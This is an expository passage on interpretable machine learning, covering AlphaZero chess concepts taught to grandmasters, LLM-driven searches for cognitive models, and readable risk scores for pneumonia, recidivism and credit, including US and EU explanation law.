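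The researchers could read the programs the system produced. One of the best programs gives extra weight to the most reliable expert, by an amount that varies between participants. The same idea appeared in several other runs. The researchers didn't test whether psychologists who hadn't built the system could use the programs to predict choices.

A search of this kind can also work without a network to guide it. A language model writes many candidate programs, a computer fits each one to recorded behavior, and the best become the starting point for the next batch. This resembles the formula search that recovered Newton's law, but a program can also contain memory and conditions. Castro and colleagues (2025) applied the method to people, rats and fruit flies learning which option gives the most reward. For each species, they found programs that predicted behavior better than scientists' leading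 handwritten models. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) notes that such searches usually leave the language model's weights unchanged. It instead trains the model to state theories of people's choices in words.

A theory written as code can still contain meaningless constants. Suppose a program multiplies every reward by two constants, labelled "motivation" and "attention". The data can fix only their product, so 2 and 3 fit exactly as well as 1 and 6, and neither constant alone measures anything about the person. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, argue that earlier searches for such programs often pursued accuracy at the expense of sound structure. Their system, DisCo, rejects programs with an invalid structure and removes redundant constants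 during the search. On three behavioral tasks, its programs predicted about as well as models designed for each task. Without the structural constraints, the search tended to produce programs that violated known facts about behavior, and their constants were less consistently related to other measures of the participants' cognition.

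## Chess: teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The psychologists who used Centaur to improve their theories ended up with a formula or a short program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to pass on what a network had learned without writing it down. They showed four of the world's best chess players how the program AlphaZero played certain positions, then tested whether the players could find AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

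### Moves that come without reasons

Google DeepMind built AlphaZero to learn games from their rules alone, by playing against itself and correcting its mistakes. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, after four hours of self-play it could beat Stockfish, the best rival chess program, which was already stronger than any human grandmaster.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search follows promising moves several turns ahead, applies the network to the positions it reaches, and picks the line of play with the best prospects. If a player wants to know why AlphaZero moved its queen, the program can show the continuation its search found and a number rating it, but neither helps the player recognize other positions that call for a similar move.

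The best-known move of this kind came from AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the top professionals, in March 2016. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that move 37 of the second game surprised the commentators, and that DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose. He had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but after this move he called it creative. One of the engineers called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program". Both descriptions are reasonable, because a short training procedure can produce a network that nobody can summarize.

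In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used probes to recover many human chess concepts from the network, though it was not trained on human games. As with the orbit networks, however, a probe can find only the concepts someone thinks to look for. The LessWrong post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the chess study to the idea in AI alignment research that methods without human labels should keep working on systems that surpass people.

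### Finding a concept without a name

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps somebody solve a task, and they represent it as a direction in the network's activity. In one layer they studied, each chess position produces 16,384 numbers, one per neuron. A direction is another list of 16,384 numbers, most of them zero. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the position's score for that concept.

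The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, since those were more likely to be new to people. They compared two versions of the program that were 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions where the two versions chose different moves.

For each of these positions, the search supplies the line of play that AlphaZero chose and worse lines that it rejected. A program then looks for the direction v with the smallest entries that gives the chosen line at least as high a score as a rejected one at every step:

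minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line. A list of zeros would satisfy this inequality as written, so a useful search must also require some gap between the scores. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something.

Suppose the network had only three units, with values (2, 5, 1) for a chosen line and (4, 3, 1) for a rejected one. The chosen line has a higher value on the second unit and a lower value on the first, so either difference could reflect the concept. If a second comparison gives (3, 4, 2) for the chosen line and (1, 2, 5) for the rejected one, the first unit is now higher in the chosen line, and only the second unit's difference fits both comparisons. The researchers narrowed down their directions in the same way, by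 comparing each chosen line with rejected lines that branched off at different moves.

Most of the resulting directions were useless for teaching, so the researchers used two filters to remove them. The first tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The researchers discarded 97.6% of the candidates because they had no suitable student.

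The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from each set of patterns, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

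The novelty filter compares games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play because they think it is bad can pass as new. The players' own reactions are therefore important evidence that the concepts were unfamiliar.

### A queen that retreats and a queen given away

In one position, White's queen and rooks, the most powerful pieces, stand close to Black's poorly defended king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press the attack, since trapping the king wins the game. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to White's own edge of the board to regroup on the other side. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to organize a defense, but according to AlphaZero's analysis it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies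 it.

In a puzzle for a different concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's move leaves a gap in front of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White stands better after this trade because of the gap, and would be lost without it.

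In a second, quite different puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn right beside White's own king five moves later. This breaks two common rules, to keep your pawns and to shelter your king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They compared the concept's direction with directions for concepts that already have names, and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. These links fit the puzzles, but they would also fit many ordinary plans, and nobody could work out AlphaZero's move from them.

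### Four grandmasters, thirteen concepts

All four players held or had held a world championship title. Each received three or four concepts, with no overlap between players. In the first of three phases, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated or gave them a verbal explanation.

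The researchers counted a puzzle as solved if the player's answer agreed with AlphaZero's solution.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's moves | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. For the concept with the queen sacrifice, the player's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

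The players also wrote comments, calling some ideas "clever" and "something new". One called a plan useful but "not natural", and even after seeing a solution, a player described it as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". One explained that the quiet queen move stops an enemy knight from reaching a strong square, protects a pawn, and puts the queen in a better place if White later gives up the other pawn. So the players could give reasons for particular moves, even though nobody had given them any.

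### What the higher scores are evidence of

The sample is very small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Nearly half of the total gain came from the one player who had solved none of the puzzles at first, and a score that low is likely to rise on a second set even without teaching.

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error can't be right if the other published numbers are. Scores are whole numbers of puzzles, and they rose for eight concepts and fell for two, for a total gain of eleven. The standard error must therefore be at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. As a cruder check, if each of the ten changed scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5%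 of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

A larger problem is that the study describes no control group. All four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, so the results can't show whether they learned particular concepts or just learned to look harder for strange moves, such as retreats and sacrifices. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas, so they should be harder to influence in this way. That is plausible, though these same players had missed three quarters of the puzzles in the first phase.

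The earlier test on networks did include a comparison, in which some students trained on a concept's examples and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first group did better on the concept's test positions, but it also did better on random positions. At least part of what those students learned was therefore general chess skill, and the same could be true of the grandmasters. A control group of grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then take the same final test. The test could also include positions where the surprising move is a mistake. Players who had learned to expect queen retreats, but not when they work, would get these positions wrong.

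The players' written comments aren't enough to tell whether they had learned the concepts, because a player can calculate a move from scratch and give sound reasons for it without recognizing anything it shares with the earlier puzzles.

After the teaching, the players predicted AlphaZero's move in 47% of the test positions. This is respectable fidelity, since the researchers had picked positions where AlphaZero's plans are hardest to foresee. But the players' skill isn't a theory of AlphaZero's choices, because another person can't read it and use it. It is also uncertain whether AlphaZero itself uses these concepts, because a direction that separates chosen lines from rejected ones may correlate with the choice without causing it. Schut and colleagues list the difficulty of proving such causal links among the general limitations of concept-based explanations.

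### If physicists cannot follow the solution

A chess player can benefit from a good move without being able to explain it, but physicists usually want an explanation. The journalist Grace Huckins discusses this problem in *The Prediction Revolution*, a book on AI and science that MIT Technology Review excerpted in November 2026. According to a summary of the excerpt in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Huckins warns that extracting fundamental laws from a network may not advance science if people can't make sense of the laws.

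Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

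Been Kim of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the chess study, now researches how to teach people at least part of what a network has learned. She borrows from education research the "zone of proximal development", which covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The study recruited world champions because they were the people most likely to be close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from it. Kim accepts that people may learn nothing from complex scientific networks, but she wants her young children to be able to become experts in something and enjoy understanding it deeply. Hall and Vold, in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns*, also argue that people should treat AI as a teacher and not just a tool, and should study how it won at Go.

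Krenn and Kim could both be right, since they set different standards. A physicist who had learned to guess a network's answers, as the grandmasters did, would have gained something by Kim's standard but would fall far short of Krenn's. Huckins raises two doubts about using the chess method in science: science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would be unhappy with methods they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. The first doubt depends on the field, since a chemist could practice predicting which molecules a network will rate highly and check each guess at once. The second is harder to answer, because other scientists can't check an intuition as they can the formula that Lemos and colleagues extracted from their solar-system network.

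How much people can learn from a network may also depend on how different its concepts are from their own. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess network, a grandmaster-level transformer. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. The researchers interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers might instead have discarded information no longer needed to choose a move, which would be less worrying for anyone hoping to learn from the network.

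Another difficulty with Krenn's hope of breaking solutions into understandable pieces is that a physicist would still need to know how the pieces fit together before the whole solution made sense. The same problem appears on a small scale in the chess study. Schut and colleagues looked for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may involve several, and they leave open how concepts combine. In chess, a grandmaster can fill that gap by calculating the moves that follow.

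## Medical, criminal-justice and credit risk scores: readable rules against black boxes

Many doctors, judges and lenders now consult a risk score, which a program computes from a table with one row per person and columns such as age, blood pressure or number of earlier arrests. Unlike chess players, who can see from the rest of the game whether a move was good, they often never learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. The people affected by their decisions may also want reasons.

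### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

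The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients. Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained why. Another of the project's methods had produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a program that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them that care.

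The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to repair it, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they had found it only because a different model was readable, and they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant patients, for instance, might also have looked safe because they received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma rule, but as a single weight they could change.

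By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a model that was meant to make this sacrifice unnecessary. A *generalized additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The risk of death is then 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for ten pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and a doctor can view each of these terms as a colored map. With one term for each of the 46 inputs, the model had 56 terms in total.

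The graphs are the model's built-in theory, and someone who has them can work out any prediction by hand. A patient who is average in every respect has a score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 and raises the risk to 14%. Also having a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least another 1, which raises the risk to at least about 30%.

The table gives the AUC for predicting pneumonia deaths, on 4,352 patients not used in training, and for predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days.

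| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairwise terms matched or beat the black boxes, to within about 0.001. On these pneumonia patients, the 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put it roughly level with the additive model.

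The additive model had also learned the asthma rule, but as a visible graph that an expert could delete or redraw so that asthma raised the risk. Two other graphs showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which looked suspicious for the same reason. The heart-rate graph exposed a fault in the data. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had entered every normal rate as 0.

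Editing the asthma graph would probably make the model slightly less accurate on the test patients, since asthma patients in those hospitals did die less often. Caruana (2022) said in the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original model is the right one for a health insurer, which wants to predict how patients will fare under the usual care. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on that care. A test on past patients can't show which version is better for treatment, because it measures only how well each version predicts what happened under the old decisions. Readable graphs can't show this either, since they show associations and not causes, but they let someone who knows medicine see the problem.

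The second task shows that one patient's score can have a short explanation even when the model as a whole has no compact theory. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, far too many for anyone to review, so Caruana and colleagues instead examined the terms that mattered most for three patients. One had a predicted risk of 93%, largely because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

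### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can interpret directly. The usual alternative was to keep the black box and fit a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the simpler model must sometimes disagree with the black box, because if it always agreed, it could replace the black box. If the two agree on 90% of people, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

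Rudin's example of an unfaithful explanation is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organization, fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a score based only on those two factors could produce the same result. ProPublica's model could therefore match the scores (fidelity) without showing how COMPAS computes them (faithfulness).

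Rudin also points out that COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a defendant who can't see how the score works will struggle to find the mistake.

The case for readable models would be weaker if they predicted much less accurately than black boxes. Rudin calls the belief that they must be less accurate a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns.

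### Why a simple model is often among the best

Rudin argues that if very many models are about equally good, a situation called the Rashomon effect, some of them are probably simple. Breiman had used the same effect to argue against readable models.

Noise can make many different sets of predictions equally accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 defendants each have an even chance of being arrested again. A model will be right about 100 of these 200 on average, whatever it predicts. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of predictions for them, a number with 61 digits. All have the same expected accuracy, so a short rule needs to match only one of them.

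*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves conditions under which some simple model must be almost as accurate as the best model. It defines the *Rashomon set* as all models that are almost as accurate as the best one, and the *Rashomon ratio* as the share of the models under consideration that belong to this set. The proof assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains every model within δ of one of its members, it must contain a simple model. If it contains several such regions that don't overlap, it must contain at least that many simple models.

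*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why the Rashomon ratio, the share of models of a given kind that are about equally good, tends to be large in criminal justice, health care and lending. When outcomes are noisy, complex models fit the noise and do badly on held-out data, so analysts switch to simpler kinds of model, which have larger Rashomon ratios. Rudin acknowledged in 2025 that the effect may be weaker when outcomes aren't noisy.

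The argument applies only to models fitted to real outcomes, not to those fitted to another model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that imitating an already chosen black box generally reduces accuracy. In the example, a rule that imitates one particular black box must reproduce all of its arbitrary predictions for the 200 defendants, and there is no reason to expect a short rule to do that. This favors building a theory in from the start, since an extracted theory may have to be long only because so many of the black box's predictions are arbitrary.

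A simple model may exist and still be hard to find. Rudin's method for finding short rule lists is to minimize

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search for the braking formula used the same kind of length penalty, but here the number of possible lists is enormous. A program called CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without checking each one, and can prove that the list it returns has the lowest possible total.

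### Three rules against COMPAS

CORELS took less than a minute to find this list in data on defendants from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

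*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared CORELS lists with COMPAS on ten test sets, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of arrest. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by about two points between test sets, so the two were about equally accurate. Both methods also wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones, which shows that a readable rule can make racially uneven mistakes even if, like the list above, it doesn't mention race.

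The list matches the accuracy of COMPAS, but it isn't a theory of what COMPAS predicts. Two models that are each right about 66 people in 100 could disagree about as many as 68, if they never make the same mistake. A defendant can't learn from the list why COMPAS gave them a high score. Rudin proposes using the list instead of COMPAS.

The tie with COMPAS is also weaker evidence against black boxes than it appears. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be readable if the company published it. It is a black box because it is a trade secret. Rudin's better evidence comes from standard machine-learning methods, which can be as complex as the data allow. They predict rearrest, under many definitions of it, about as well as the readable methods do.

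In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models predicted as well as black boxes on the contest's data.

Rudin sees little commercial incentive to sell readable models, because a company can't charge much for three published rules. She therefore proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would only require companies to report how accurate the best readable model is.

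### What readability costs in accuracy

Recent benchmarks suggest that readable models commonly lose some accuracy, but often only a little. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 used in earlier research because they represent real prediction tasks on tables. It ranked the models with the Elo system used in chess. One of them was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern version of Caruana's additive model. The tuned EBM scored 1236, and LightGBM, a leading system of boosted trees, scored 1450. That gap means the EBM should predict better than LightGBM on about 23% of datasets. The EBM still scored well above a random forest with default settings, which the researchers fixed at 1000.

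The gap has probably widened since then. *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) reported a rating of 1723 on the same benchmark for a new pretrained network, though ratings calculated against different groups of competitors aren't strictly comparable.

Elo ratings show how often a model wins but not by how much. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, on seven datasets. Boosted trees beat the better of logistic regression and a decision tree on all seven, by 0.015 on two datasets and by 0.19 on the one with the largest gap. A lender or hospital would have to measure the gap on its own data, because it couldn't infer it from an average.

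Other comparisons favor readable models more. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that the EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost, another system of boosted trees, on a large collection of regression datasets, which involve predicting a quantity. The results depend heavily on the choice of datasets, and TabArena's were selected more carefully.

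Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, the EBM and symbolic regression did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. So symbolic regression's single formula often predicted about as well as the EBM's set of curves. For yes-or-no predictions, which include most risk scores, the EBM had a slight lead and most of the other methods overlapped. One would expect such overlap if the argument from many good models is right.

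A model that is readable in principle can also be hard to read in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps of modern additive models are often so jagged that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative adds up 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. In the table, lower is better for the first two rows and higher is better for the last two.

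| Task and measure | Straight lines | EBM, single inputs | Koike's 15 terms | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, error | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| California house prices, error | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Survival on the Titanic, AUC | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Diabetes, AUC | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

For survival and diabetes, linear models predict nearly as well as any other model. For bicycle rentals and house prices, each simplification loses a good deal of accuracy. This difference fits the argument about noise, because whether a person has diabetes depends on much that a health survey doesn't record, while bicycle rentals closely follow the hour and the weather. Such gaps can also arise because additive models lose accuracy when an outcome depends on many inputs acting together, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised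 Architectures* (2026).

A single pixel in an image or letter in a text means almost nothing alone. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, nevertheless claims that image networks can become much more interpretable without losing accuracy. The main example in Rudin's 2018 paper is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary network the researchers built it from.

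This is an improvement, because the comparisons are steps in the computation rather than an explanation added later. But a deep network still computes how similar two birds' heads are, so nobody could work out the result for a new photograph without running it. The bird network therefore has no compact theory by the standard that the pneumonia graphs meet. Language models built around named concepts face the same difficulty.

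### Extracting rules from a network

Sometimes an organization already has a network and wants rules that describe it. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) presents a method that evolves such rules. It starts with 100 lists of rules such as "if this measurement is above 15 and that one is below 3, predict disease." It scores each list by how often it agrees with the network and improves the lists over 200 generations, much as symbolic regression improves formulas. When several rules apply to a patient, the method combines their predictions by vote, and when no rule applies, it uses a default prediction.

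Lists evolved only for agreement averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, so Kodavanti and colleagues added a second goal of using as few conditions as possible. This cut the averages to between 1.5 and 14.

The method was tested on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. In each case, a small network was trained on patients whose measurements were all near the middle of the range, and patients with extreme values were kept as out-of-distribution tests. The table shows the short rule lists when "near the middle" meant the middle 80% of the data. The last column covers rules of the same kind that the program evolved on the real diagnoses, without a network.

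| Dataset | Conditions | Network, ordinary patients | NeuroRule, ordinary patients | Network, extreme patients | NeuroRule, extreme patients | Rules without a network, extreme patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.5 | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| Heart disease | 7.0 | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| Diabetes | 5.8 | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 70.9% |

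Kodavanti and colleagues repeated the test with the middle 90% and 95% of the data. The short lists were more accurate than the network on extreme patients in seven of all nine comparisons. The exceptions were breast cancer and diabetes, both with the 95% split. On breast cancer, the network was clearly more accurate, at 98.7% against 93.0%.

The paper suggests that the advantage arises because the network smooths out noise in the diagnoses, giving the rules a cleaner target. This fits the results for long lists, where imitating the network beat learning from the real diagnoses on extreme patients in eight of nine comparisons. For short lists, though, imitation won only four of nine comparisons on ordinary patients and four of nine on extreme patients. The network seems to have contributed nothing once the rules had to be short, and brevity alone may explain why they held up on extreme patients.

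The rules can only outperform the network by disagreeing with it, so a larger advantage makes them a worse description of it. For breast cancer, the network was right about every ordinary patient, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% is also their fidelity. On extreme patients, the rules were right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network, so the two disagreed about at least 16.6% of these patients and the rules' fidelity was at most 83.4%. A hospital could reasonably adopt the rules in place of the network, but they would be an unreliable guide to the network's predictions for unusual patients. The paper reports no separate figure for fidelity and no test of whether the network uses the same measurements as the rules.

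The method can also work without the original data, by generating random patients and recording the network's predictions for them, but the resulting rules were usually less accurate. With the 95% split, the accuracy of long lists for breast cancer on ordinary patients fell from 89.9% to 82.4%, because many of the generated patients were unlike any in the network's training data and its predictions for them were poor.

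*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) describes a readable model built from connected logical operations such as AND and OR. The model trains on both the true answers and the probabilities that a neural network assigns to each possible answer. On 20 datasets, adding the network's probabilities raised the readable model's accuracy by up to 15%, sometimes above the network's own, though the benefit varied.

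Another approach is to train the network so that rules can describe it. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post, discusses a method that penalizes a network during training if a decision tree would need many questions to imitate it. The resulting networks predicted much better than simple trees did. But the imitating trees matched the networks' predictions only about 85–90% of the time. A commenter raised the same objection as Rudin, asking what happens if something goes wrong in the remaining cases, and the post's author had no good answer.

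### Whether people decide better with a readable model

The asthma case suggests that readable models help people catch mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw a clear model, with its inputs and their weights displayed, and others saw only its predictions.

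Participants who saw the clear model with two inputs were best at predicting its output, so it did serve them as a theory. But they didn't follow its advice any more sensibly than the others. The model priced a few unusual apartments far too high, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting these mistakes than people who saw a black box, probably because the weights gave them too much to look at and they overlooked the strange apartment.

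Later studies have found similarly little benefit. In a randomized trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written cases. They were right 73% of the time without help. Advice from a good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with an explanation, and the 2.2-point difference could have been due to chance. The explanations were highlighted regions of X-rays, so the trial tested extracted explanations rather than a readable model.

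In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and providing explanations made no significant difference.

The pneumonia researchers knew medicine, had time to inspect the whole model, and were looking for reasons not to use it. The participants in these experiments had only about a minute per case and had to spot a mistake in a single prediction. A readable model plausibly helps the first group and distracts the second. To get the benefit, a hospital would have its experts review and edit the model before anyone uses it, and wouldn't rely on the doctor at the bedside to catch what they missed.

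### Credit, where the law demands reasons

In lending, someone is entitled to an explanation of the decision, whether or not the explanation improves anyone's judgment. Lenders long relied on logistic regression but have increasingly turned to boosted trees and random forests because they predict better. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes a trade-off for lenders, since the more accurate models are harder to explain.

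In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a person who is refused credit to the specific, principal reasons. The lender either sends them in an *adverse-action notice* or tells the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, and the official commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

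With an additive score, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Suppose successful applicants average 60 points for the length of their credit history and 40 for their level of debt, and a refused applicant got 20 and 35. The applicant lost 40 points on the first factor and only 5 on the second, so the principal reason is a short credit history. In a black box, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so there is no single correct measure of how much each contributed to the refusal. Lenders can use an approximation such as SHAP, which averages a factor's effect over many combinations of the others, but Koike notes that such explanations can differ substantially from how the model behaves.

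A notice must therefore be faithful, in that it names factors that really counted, but the act doesn't require fidelity, so the applicant can't use the notice to work out what the lender would decide in another case. The duty is binding law in late 2026. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that lenders can't excuse themselves by saying their algorithm is too complex to explain. That advice interpreted the act, and the duty would stand without it.

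European law requires something closer to a theory, because the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under the regulation had to be accurate, complete or faithful.

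The EU Court of Justice answered part of this question on February 27, 2025, when it ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either one. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different data. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

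Unlike an American notice, a statement such as "with 1,000 euros less debt, you would have passed" lets the customer predict one other outcome, but it is still far from a theory of the whole model. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person, so the easiest change for the company to report may not be one the customer can make.

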